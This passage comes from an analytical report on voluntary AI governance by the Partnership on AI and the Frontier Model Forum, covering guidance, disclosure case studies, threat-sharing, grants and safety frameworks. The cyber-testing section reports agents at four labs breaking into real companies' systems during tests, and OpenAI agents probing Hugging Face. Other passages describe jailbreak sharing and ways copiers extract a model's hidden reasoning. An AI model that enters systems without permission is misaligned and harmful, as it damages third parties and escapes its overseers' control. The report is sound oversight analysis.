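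In 2023 the Partnership also promised to publish case examples of the guidance in use every year, through a public reporting process. An August 2026 copy of the Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for foundation models lists none. Its six entries run from the release of the guidance to the article of 26 November 2024 that offered lessons to the European Union. The latest update on the guidance's own site dates from July 2024, and Google's chatbot still appears there as Bard, a name Google dropped that year.

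The workstream therefore looks dormant, although the guidance remains online. The Partnership may have continued some of the work under its general AI safety programme, and it said in November 2024 that it would focus next on AI agents. But it has not carried out its plan to update the model categories regularly and report on how the guidance is used, at least not where a developer looking for the guidance would find it.

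Developers do many of the things on the list, but this is poor evidence that the guidance influenced them, because the Partnership itself names system cards among the "existing and emerging best practices" that companies should align with. The pre-systems card would be a better test because it was a less familiar idea. Unlike a frontier AI framework or a system card, it would commit a developer to a plan for one particular model before work on that model started. If such cards had begun to appear after October 2023, the guidance would be a likely cause. But the baseline only asks developers to submit the card to regulators where the law requires it, so a company could write one for every model without outsiders knowing.

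### The synthetic media practices

*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* appeared in February 2023, eight months before the Partnership's foundation-model guidance. It sets out 20 practices for organisations that build tools for synthetic media, create it or distribute it. Much of the text concerns disclosure. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is information inside the file, such as a watermark or a record of origin that follows C2PA, a technical standard for tracing a file's origin and changes.

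The Partnership describes the practices as "a constitution, not a set of laws", and says it won't audit or certify anyone. Supporters instead agreed to join meetings and contribute a case example or analysis every year. The Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists ten organisations that joined at the launch: Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and three synthetic media start-ups. Eight more joined later, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

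All 18 submitted a case. The ten from the launch supporters came out in March 2024, along with one the Partnership wrote itself. Cases from Meta, Microsoft, the child safety group Thorn, the image authentication company Truepic and researchers at Stanford University followed in November 2024. The last three, from Google and the non-profits Meedan and Code for Africa, were out by June 2025.

This is a better record than most voluntary programmes have, but it falls short of the original promise. Each of the ten launch supporters should have produced two case studies by February 2025. The Partnership lists one for each on its site and now describes the requirement as a single in-depth study. The supporters also chose to join, knowing that they would have to write about themselves. They do not include Midjourney, a popular image generator, or the anonymous makers of the worst material.

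### What the supporters disclosed

Some of the cases explain how companies responded to setbacks. OpenAI had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was not accurate enough. The Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image* explains that this experience led the company to release its image detector slowly. Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024 and found that even minor edits triggered the label, which surprised the people who had posted them. It changed the label to "AI info", according to the Partnership's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Users could already see both changes, so the cases mostly added the companies' reasons.

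The 20 practices leave enough to judgment that the two broadcasters reached opposite decisions about using AI to hide the identity of people they had interviewed. The BBC did it in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, where the narrator announced it and a caption appeared with every altered face. CBC decided against it because it was not satisfied with how much responsibility the software's provider took for misuse, and because it thought audiences did not yet know enough about synthetic media. Both decisions are defensible, and each broadcaster explained its reasons.

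Some of the other cases are about what one company needs from another. Bumble wrote that the C2PA standard would solve its problems detecting fake profile pictures if the whole industry adopted it, and TikTok asked the companies that build AI tools to mark their output. The video company Synthesia described checking content before its customers could publish it, and gave examples of difficult requests about sexual health and cryptocurrency. For an awareness campaign, D-ID animated images of people killed by domestic violence, and it described how their families helped write the scripts.

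Non-profits and academics used the exercise to criticise the approach. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt (2024), in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argued that labelling, a central technique in the practices, does little against such material. A label saying that such an image is artificial does not make it acceptable. Meedan studied abusive content aimed at women in South Asia and called on social media platforms to give researchers more access to their data, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. Meta and TikTok, two of the platforms with such data, supported the same practices.

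### What the Partnership concluded

The Partnership drew seven best practices from the first 11 cases. Tool builders should moderate content rather than leave it all to social networks, and should embed signals in what their tools produce. Creators should label even artistic work, in a way that suits it, and seek consent from the real people they depict, or from relatives if the person is dead. When making satire, they should consider how powerful the target is. Organisations should write down how they decide difficult cases. The public needs more education before labels will work well.

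The Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) also assesses the exercise itself, more frankly than most such reports. It acknowledges that critics of voluntary frameworks see a "facade of rigor", and that technology companies often promote such frameworks to hold off regulation. The Partnership could not make anyone follow its practices, so it enforced the duty to report instead, hoping the reports would give outsiders material to hold companies to account. The Partnership also found the cases uneven. The template was open-ended, some supporters described real decisions while others wrote in generalities, and the staff had to push for detail. For the next round, the Partnership narrowed the subject to direct disclosure.

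In the same report the Partnership criticised one of its best-known supporters, OpenAI, by name. OpenAI's image generator refused to depict public figures such as Barack Obama. The Partnership accepted that this probably reflected a judgement about harm, but pointed out that it also blocked satire, and asked OpenAI and others to be more open about how they weighed the two. The criticism was mild, but it went further than the Forum did over its members' baselines for risk.

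The conclusions became more specific after all 18 cases were in. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) recommended reviewing policies every quarter, setting up dedicated teams for election material and child abuse material, publishing regular compliance reports and considering outside verification where the stakes are high. The first three are specific enough that a company could fail to meet them, and outsiders could at least see whether it published the reports. Leibowicz and Cardona drew the recommendations from what they called a "limited sample" and described them as the Partnership's own, so the supporters have not agreed to them.

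The Partnership's guidance did not settle when media is "synthetic enough" to need a label. In March 2024 the Partnership planned to add clearer thresholds, but it had none to offer when Meta started labelling two months later and ran into this problem. In June 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona were still calling for industry-wide thresholds to separate edits that matter from edits that don't.

### Whether the practices changed anything

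OpenAI is the partner whose practice the guidance most plausibly shaped. OpenAI (2024) classed itself as a builder in its submission. According to the Partnership's summary, the practices guided the company on how to disclose that DALL-E had made an image and how to explain the limits of disclosure. The timing also fits, since the practices recommended indirect disclosure in February 2023 and OpenAI began adding C2PA data to DALL-E 3 images in 2024.

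But the practices cite C2PA as an existing standard, and other builders, including Adobe, were already using it. In a later statement supporting the European Commission's code on AI-generated content, OpenAI attributed its progress on provenance to internal research, product development and cooperation with the wider industry. That cooperation could include the Partnership, along with many others. Elections in 2024 and the prospect of European rules gave OpenAI further reasons to act.

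Meta's use of labels has a more direct explanation. After considering a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, the company's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, recommended labeling altered media that could mislead people, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. Meta would therefore have had a reason to introduce labels without the Partnership. Its case study could still have helped other platforms avoid the same mistake, which would also count as transmission, but the evidence would have to come from those platforms.

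The case studies are therefore good evidence of what the supporters did but weaker evidence of why. The Partnership could have learned more about their reasons by asking each supporter what it had planned before it read the practices and what it then changed. This would have taken little effort, since Birch, in the earlier example, could have answered in a sentence.

### Documentation, incidents and agents

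The Partnership has worked on documentation since 2019, when it started ABOUT ML, a project on what developers should record about a machine learning system, from data collection to maintenance in use. Researchers at Google, Microsoft, IBM and elsewhere had already proposed standard formats, such as model cards for models and datasheets for data, so the project largely codified existing proposals. In its deployment guidance, the Partnership says developers should align their disclosures with these formats. In 2024 it compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks and recommended ways to make them compatible. That could save companies from writing the same facts in several forms, though it would not make them disclose more.

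The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, also began at the Partnership, which later handed it to a separate organisation. It relies largely on news coverage, so it can include failures that a company would rather not discuss, but it misses those that never reach the press. Under the deployment guidance, notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents is a baseline practice for developers, while giving anonymised data to shared databases is only recommended. Neither practice requires developers to tell the public.

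In November 2024, the Partnership on AI named agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, as its next focus. The frontier checklist from the same month already treats "agentic AI" as one sign that a model belongs in the highest category, so all 22 guidelines apply to agents. The guidelines include monitoring for risks from combining a model with others, which matters when agents work together. But they were not written with agents in mind, and they don't cover which actions an agent should need permission for or who should be able to stop it mid-task. The Partnership's newer work will have to cover these questions, and as with the 2023 guidance, the Partnership can't make developers adopt it.

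### Breadth, legitimacy and precision

One argument for including civil society is that legislators have reason to distrust safety rules that only the regulated companies wrote. Wafa Ben-Hassine of the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network, who sat on the steering committee, praised the process behind the guidance for drawing on many perspectives. Broader participation also changes what the guidance covers. The frontier checklist has separate guidelines on human rights, the environment and the risk of severe job losses, which have no equivalent in the Forum's work on severe dangers.

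Despite the Partnership's breadth, one of these additions is more exact than almost anything in the Forum's general documents. It recommends that developers pay the people who label data and check model outputs more than the local living wage, or use contractors that do. Following this recommendation would cost a company money, and an auditor with access to the payroll could tell whether it had done so.

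The guidance is very general, however, about the dangers that most concern frontier developers. A safety team needs to know which test result should stop a release. The Partnership on AI recommends evaluations, red teaming and a process for deciding when not to release a model, but its frontier checklist contains no capability threshold and names no test for a dangerous capability. By November 2024 the Seoul commitments had already obliged many leading developers to set thresholds. For three of the guidelines, the Partnership refers developers to the Forum for help in developing the methods. But the Forum's own reports show that it left the choice of tests and pass marks to the developers.

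It is hard to blame the vagueness on civil society, because the six companies in the Forum could not agree on a baseline for acceptable risk even without campaigners taking part. A likelier cause is that both organisations write guidance for companies that can decline to follow it, and a precise rule would give some of those companies a reason to decline.

Giving companies legitimacy without checks also has drawbacks. A company whose employee helped to draft the guidance can cite its work with the ACLU and the Ada Lovelace Institute, even though, according to the small print, the text does not represent the company's views. The company then benefits from the non-profits' reputation, while they get no means of finding out what it does. Doubts of this kind contributed to the departure of the digital rights group Access Now in 2020, and the Partnership's reliance on money from some of the same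 companies adds to them.

The synthetic media practices had an even more varied set of supporters than the foundation-model guidance, and their wording is no stricter. They still led to 18 public accounts, some of them embarrassing or critical, because the Partnership required listed supporters to report. It could have asked the same of the eight companies whose staff helped draft the foundation-model guidance.

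## Threat-information sharing and joint research grants

Any developer can read the guidance of the Forum and the Partnership without joining either. Membership matters more for sharing information that companies would not publish, and for funding research that would help all of them but that none wants to pay for alone. The Forum runs a confidential channel for warnings between its members and manages a research fund that its founders set up with outside donors, both of which a single company would struggle to replace.

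### What the agreement covers

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of safety information. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

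Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and a warning about one might describe the attackers, their methods or the traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

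Suppose one company finds a series of prompts that gets its model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, but publishing the prompts would also give them to attackers. Under the agreement, the company can send the prompts to its rivals' safety teams, who can test their own models the same day. Otherwise, each company would have to discover the weakness separately or wait for an attacker to find it.

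Only members receive the information. The Forum says it brings together the teams who build the defences, but its public descriptions don't specify whether every warning goes to all six companies or how quickly a member should pass one on.

Recipients may use shared information only for the nine purposes the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026. These include detecting attackers, testing models, fixing flaws in a company's own systems and training a model to close a known safety gap. A company that hears about a new cyber ability in a rival's model may therefore use the information to plan its safety tests, but not to build a better product. This limit is hard to police because engineers can't forget what a rival's model can do, and the Forum mentions no check on how members use the information.

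Legal uncertainty also discourages sharing. Besides the guidance on antitrust and export controls, Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to a government agency. The Forum also worries that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme creates a duty to report to a regulator. Governments do not yet receive information through the Forum's channel, though many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

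### What members have shared

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The update contained no figures. Three months later the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but described none. By late June 2026, the channel's page, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed only three updates: the original announcement, the progress update and the May brief.

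The Forum could report, without giving attackers anything useful, how many of the six companies had contributed, how long a typical warning took to reach the others, and how many safeguards members had changed as a result. Meserole told Congress that sharing should focus on signal and not volume. That is a fair reason not to publish the number of warnings, since a company could raise it by sending trivial ones, but it doesn't apply to how quickly warnings reach other members.

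In its most specific example, which predates the agreement, the Forum briefed researchers at other member companies on several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. Because both companies made this work public, their rivals would have seen it anyway. The Forum gave them at most a head start and an introduction to the right people, though even a few days can matter when attackers are about to read about the same flaw.

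The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. This work benefits from several companies' data because each company sees only what its own users ask. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this.

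### The channel and model copying

The best-documented use of the channel is against adversarial distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information on it. According to the fuller text in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

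The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief published six weeks before the Bloomberg report, describes the common methods of copying a model. Copiers especially want the model's intermediate reasoning, which companies usually hide from users. To get it, they may ask the model to show its working on a hard science problem, correct a draft chain of reasoning, or explain in detail how it graded someone else's answer.

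The Forum points out that each of these requests can be innocent, which makes copying hard to detect. A teacher might well ask a model to explain a grade. The volume and pattern of requests are more revealing, but a copier who spreads the work over three companies' models shows each company only part of the pattern. If the companies share what they see, they can identify a copier that none of them would have noticed alone.

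The timing of the brief suggests that the Forum chose the topic in response to its members' concerns. According to the dates in Meserole's testimony, Google published a warning about distillation on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI wrote to a House committee about it the same day. Anthropic published its own account on 23 February, the day the Forum's brief came out. The Forum presented copying only as a safety and security problem and did not mention lost revenue.

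The agreement permits members to profile attackers "solely for safety and security purposes". A company that blocks an attacker from copying its model meets that condition even if doing so also protects its income. Accident prevention in the chemical industry likewise benefits the company that does it. But the sources told Bloomberg that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

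The public record doesn't show whether members use the channel mainly to protect revenue. OpenAI had a reason to talk about copying because it had been lobbying Congress about it. A company that warned its rivals of a way to extract weapons information from their models would have good reason not to disclose the warning publicly.

### A trial in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Each company had incidents during cybersecurity tests run by the same supplier, the Israeli start-up Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the shared supplier made this largely a supplier-management problem, not a case of four companies independently losing control of their models. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test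 systems connected to the internet, although OpenAI's models had been told they were in a simulation.

In May, Google's model Gemini entered three real companies' systems while looking for information belonging to an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. Google says the model stopped each time. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. The four companies then disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks. Google was last, on 18 September, and disclosed only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story.

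Google had informed the affected companies and the authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies.

There is no known record of any member warning the others through the Frontier Model Forum. Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, and The Business Times report that Irregular notified the developers, without mentioning the Forum. On 10 September, the Forum's list of publications and news included nothing about the incidents, although three of the four companies had disclosed theirs by then. This is only weak evidence that nobody gave a warning, because the channel is confidential and a warning might not have become public.

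Such a warning would have been within the agreement's scope, because its capabilities of concern include offensive cyber skills and autonomy, and an agent that guesses its way into a real company's system displays both. On 12 May 2026, the month of Google's incidents, the Forum had also argued that voluntary sharing channels are generally better than formal reporting for near misses and early warning signs. The supplier's mistake fits the agreement less well, because a test environment with an unintended internet connection is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. A member following the categories literally might not have thought to report it.

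If a member had noticed in May that Irregular's environment was online and warned the other three, they could have checked their own tests about two months before Irregular contacted them. After late July all four knew about the fault, so a warning could have added only details, such as how each model had behaved once it was online.

But companies can share only what they have noticed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major* describes a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting service Hugging Face in July. An independent researcher later found that they had been probing the site since 13 May. OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Between May and July, better monitoring inside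 OpenAI would probably have helped more than a better channel between companies.

The Forum could still have helped before the tests began. A source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations. Four of the Forum's six members had the same supplier and the same gap in their arrangements with it. Common terms for outside cyber tests could have settled who checks the network connection and who can stop a run. No title on the Forum's publications list up to 10 September refers to such terms. The Forum did identify the environment in which an agent runs as a layer of security, in a brief published on 3 June, before Irregular alerted the developers. Summarising the brief for Congress the next day, Meserole said that firm controls there can contain the damage when something goes wrong.

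Critics of voluntary sharing conclude from the summer's events that reporting should be mandatory. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Zaheed Kara recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training and testing. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases and a guarantee that lessons reach the whole industry. Existing law doesn't do this. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely with each other.

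The Forum and Kara disagree about what makes companies candid. The Forum fears that broad reporting duties would produce a flood of minor reports and make companies less willing to volunteer early warnings. To address this, Kara proposes piloting safe harbours to protect companies that report early and honestly. Google's incidents support his view, because a company that decides for itself whether a near miss matters has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. They don't refute the Forum, though, because Google might have told its rivals privately what it was unwilling to tell the public, which is what the channel exists to encourage.

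By September some members were working together more closely. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. It is unclear whether they did so through the Forum. If they did, this would be its most visible use since the incidents began; otherwise, three members preferred to work in a smaller group when the subject became urgent.

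### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has disclosed much more about its grants. According to the Forum's *Annual Report*, the AI Safety Fund is a $12 million initiative established in late 2023. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic backers: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't say how much each gave.

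| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| When | Launched April 2024 | Awarded November 2025 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Subjects | Biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents, synthetic content |

The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million, and the difference may be the money it also mentions giving directly to researchers. By that count, less than $2 million of the original $12 million remains. The Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and its annual report does not mention any new contributions.

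These sums are small for the companies, which have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, so the Fund is weak evidence that they make sacrifices for safety. It could still have a large effect on the research, because a grant of several hundred thousand dollars can pay for a project that a university laboratory or small non-profit would not otherwise start.

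The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed the Fund. In June 2025 it announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. An association that the companies finance and oversee now chooses who studies the dangers of their products. The Forum doesn't seem to avoid awkward topics, since its second round covers agents and cyberattacks, where its members had the most trouble in 2026. But researchers who hope for a grant may still choose not to propose work that would embarrass a member, and outsiders can't measure how often that happens.

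### From a grant to a virology test

The Forum's leading example of the Fund's achievements is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio built it to find out whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong. The test, which experts validated, has 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images. A model has to interpret the images and suggest what the researcher should do, much as an experienced colleague would.

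A model can do well on a test of textbook biology by recalling facts, but a beginner in a laboratory usually needs someone to explain why a procedure failed. A test of troubleshooting also suits the bottleneck assessments that the Forum described in April 2025, using virology troubleshooting as its example.

The grant probably belonged to the first round, which included money for biosafety evaluations. SecureBio's dataset is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics working on biological risks from AI. In its annual report, the Forum covers the test's release but does not name any developer that uses it, give any model's score or describe a release decision that the test affected. The Forum has therefore shown that the Fund helped to produce a test, but not that the test changed what any company does.

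Such a change would appear in system cards, but the meaning of a score would depend on who reported it. A Forum member may simply be using a test it helped fund in place of a similar one it would have used anyway. A developer outside the Forum has no such connection, so its use of the test would be better evidence that the test is useful, especially if it had previously reported only tests of textbook knowledge. In either case, a reader would need to know whether the company tested a version of the model that refuses less.

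The test could plausibly have existed without the Fund. SecureBio already had a team working on AI and biology, and some of the Fund's philanthropic donors could have supported it directly. Developers were also under pressure to test for biological risks and might have paid for the work themselves. The Forum does not disclose the size of the grant or whether SecureBio had other money for the project, so the annual report does not show whether the Fund paid for most of the test or a small part of it.

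But a test commissioned by a single company would probably have been less useful. The company could have kept it private, and rivals and regulators would have had reason to doubt a test that a developer designed to measure its own products. Jointly funding an outside organisation avoids much of this problem. Something like the test would most likely have appeared anyway, perhaps later or with fewer questions, and the Fund probably made it easier for people outside the companies to use. This would be a modest case of transmission if developers adopted the test sooner as a result.

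The grant is also some evidence that the Forum does more than provide reputational cover. A hard virology test can show that a member's model is more dangerous than easier tests suggested, and the company may then have to add expensive safeguards. Companies interested only in looking safe would have had little reason to help pay for such a test.

The Fund's biology work can be slow to reach its users. In another project, Nemesys Insights developed a framework for testing whether models help with bacterial threats, with about 1,000 prompts covering the stages of an attack. The dataset and research papers were still awaiting a review for information hazards when the Forum published its annual report.

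## Do members behave differently from non-members?

Outsiders can compare the Forum's six members with other developers on anything companies publish. Frontier AI frameworks suit this comparison best, because each one is dated and belongs to a specific company, and several research groups have scored them. The Partnership is harder to study this way, since most of its partners do not train large models.

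### When each developer published its first framework

A company might have published a framework because it had joined the Forum, read the Forum's briefs, or promised one at the Seoul summit. The table puts these events in order. Companies are listed in the same order as in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks.

| Date | Event | Forum member at the time? |
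|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Four companies found the Forum. Seven companies, including all six of today's members, make voluntary commitments to the White House | |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | Yes |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the Forum. In the same week, 16 companies promise at Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit | |
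| By September 2024 | Magic publishes | No |
| By the end of 2024 | Naver publishes | No |
| November 2024 | The Forum publishes its brief on the components of a framework | |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes | Yes |
| 7 February 2025 | The Forum publishes its brief on thresholds | |
| February 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon publish | Yes |
| February 2025 | G42, Cohere and xAI (in draft) publish | No |
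| February 2025 | The Paris summit takes place, and the deadline expires | |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia publishes | No |

The first three safety frameworks all came from founders of the Frontier Model Forum. But Anthropic published its framework within two months of the Forum's launch, and all three were public by August 2024, when the Forum reported that it had begun work on safety frameworks. The idea also had another source, METR, which says it introduced the concept in 2023.

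Microsoft's record does not fit well with the explanation that shared practice shapes what members do. Microsoft co-founded the Forum with the three companies that published early and could consult their specialists, but it did not publish a framework for about 18 months, until the month of the deadline. Amazon and Meta also published that month, as did three companies outside the Forum.

According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), four companies had frameworks in September 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the number more than doubled in 2025. Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in the first three months of that year. Three came from members and four from non-members, so membership can explain at most three of them, while the Seoul deadline can explain all seven.

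Membership may still have affected whether companies kept the promise. Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR lists 12 with frameworks and six without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, published documents on narrower or different subjects. So all six members kept the promise, compared with six of the 14 other signatories.

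Only Amazon, Meta and Microsoft provide a test, because the other three members had published before they signed. If each of the three had the same 43 per cent chance of publishing as a non-member, the chance of all three publishing would be about 8 per cent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. A better explanation is that these are three of the richest technology companies in the world, with large legal and policy departments and many governments watching them.

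The Forum's November 2024 brief came out in time to influence what seven companies wrote. It was public, so Cohere and xAI could use it as easily as Amazon could. They could also use METR's comparison of the first three frameworks, published that August. The thresholds brief came too late to help Meta, and the other companies had at most a few weeks to use it.

### What has happened to the frameworks since

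Companies have revised these documents several times, and some revisions made them more demanding. Google DeepMind extended its document to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta added detail on how it identifies risks.

Other revisions weakened safety frameworks. A clear example is that of xAI, which is not a Forum member. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

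The most important change came from Anthropic, which rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The previous version committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Under the new version, Anthropic would only consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers still rated Anthropic's framework the best among those of the nine companies they graded, because it defines its thresholds and risk tiers in the most detail and provides for outside reviews of its risk reports.

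The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the commitments in earlier versions of its own framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which covered the institute's index, suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable replacement in place.

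The commitment to pause was the firmest recommendation in the Forum's November 2024 brief, and at least four of the Forum's six members have since weakened their commitments. All four were still members in June 2026. This is what we would expect under the reputational account. Other members may have objected in private, but most members were making the same change, and each could justify it by pointing to competition from the others. Companies outside the Forum did no better. Under its framework, for example, xAI "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

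The law may have contributed to the retreat. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must also give regulators a framework. These rules make it harder to abandon frameworks, but a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. Because of these rules, having a framework is also no longer much evidence that a company belongs to any particular group.

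### The White House commitments

The widest comparison of members and non-members uses an older set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on subjects such as red teaming, information sharing, security and watermarking. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had an insider threat detection programme. A company got a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

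The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The six members of the Forum took the top six places, and each scored at least 60 per cent. These figures imply that the members averaged at least 64 per cent and the ten non-members at most about 47.

This gap of 17 points or more is the strongest statistical evidence that members behave differently, but it has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Inflection and the Forum's six current members. Because only one early signatory is outside the Forum, nobody can separate the effect of membership from that of signing early, or from whatever led the White House to approach those seven first.

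The other weakness is that membership itself may raise a company's score. Three of the 30 questions ask whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it has a forum or mechanism for doing so, and whether that forum shares information on risks. A member can probably answer yes to all three because it belongs to the Forum, which would add ten points to its score. Non-members may have earned some of the same points in other ways.

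Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 per cent. All ten non-members and Meta scored zero, so the other five members must have averaged about half marks. Some non-members hardly develop models and have few weights to protect, and Meta was then giving away the weights of its main models. A company could also have good security but prefer not to describe it.

The study's results are less favorable to the Partnership. Staff from OpenAI and Apple sat in the working group that drafted its foundation-model guidance in 2023, yet a year later the two companies were at opposite ends of the ranking. Apple had signed the White House commitments only five months before the study stopped collecting evidence, which may explain part of its low score, but taking part in the Partnership's work did not bring companies to a common standard.

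### Three scorecards for frameworks and conduct

METR's December 2025 comparison records which of nine elements each of the 12 frameworks contains, but it does not score the companies. The elements include capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and a plan to test models in ways that bring out their full abilities. METR checks only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed page.

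Stelling and colleagues assessed the same 12 companies in much more detail, scoring each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". The four groups of criteria (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) count equally towards the total. The standard is deliberately high, and the median score was 18 per cent.

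The scores cover only what the frameworks promised, so they can't show whether companies kept their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework said it would share evaluation results. Companies' own accounts don't help much. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded, based on xAI's survey answers, that the company had substantially implemented its framework.

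The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, using 37 indicators that include safety benchmarks, outside testing, harmful incidents and whistleblower protection. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Grades run from F, worth 0, to A+, worth 4.3. The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

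| Company | Forum member | Elements present, of 9 (METR) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 9 | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 9 | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 9 | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| G42 | No | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
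| xAI | No | 6 | 16% | 0.65 |
| Nvidia | No | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | No | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | No | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | No | 4 | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No | No framework | No framework | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | No framework | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | No framework | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | No framework | No framework | 0.33 |
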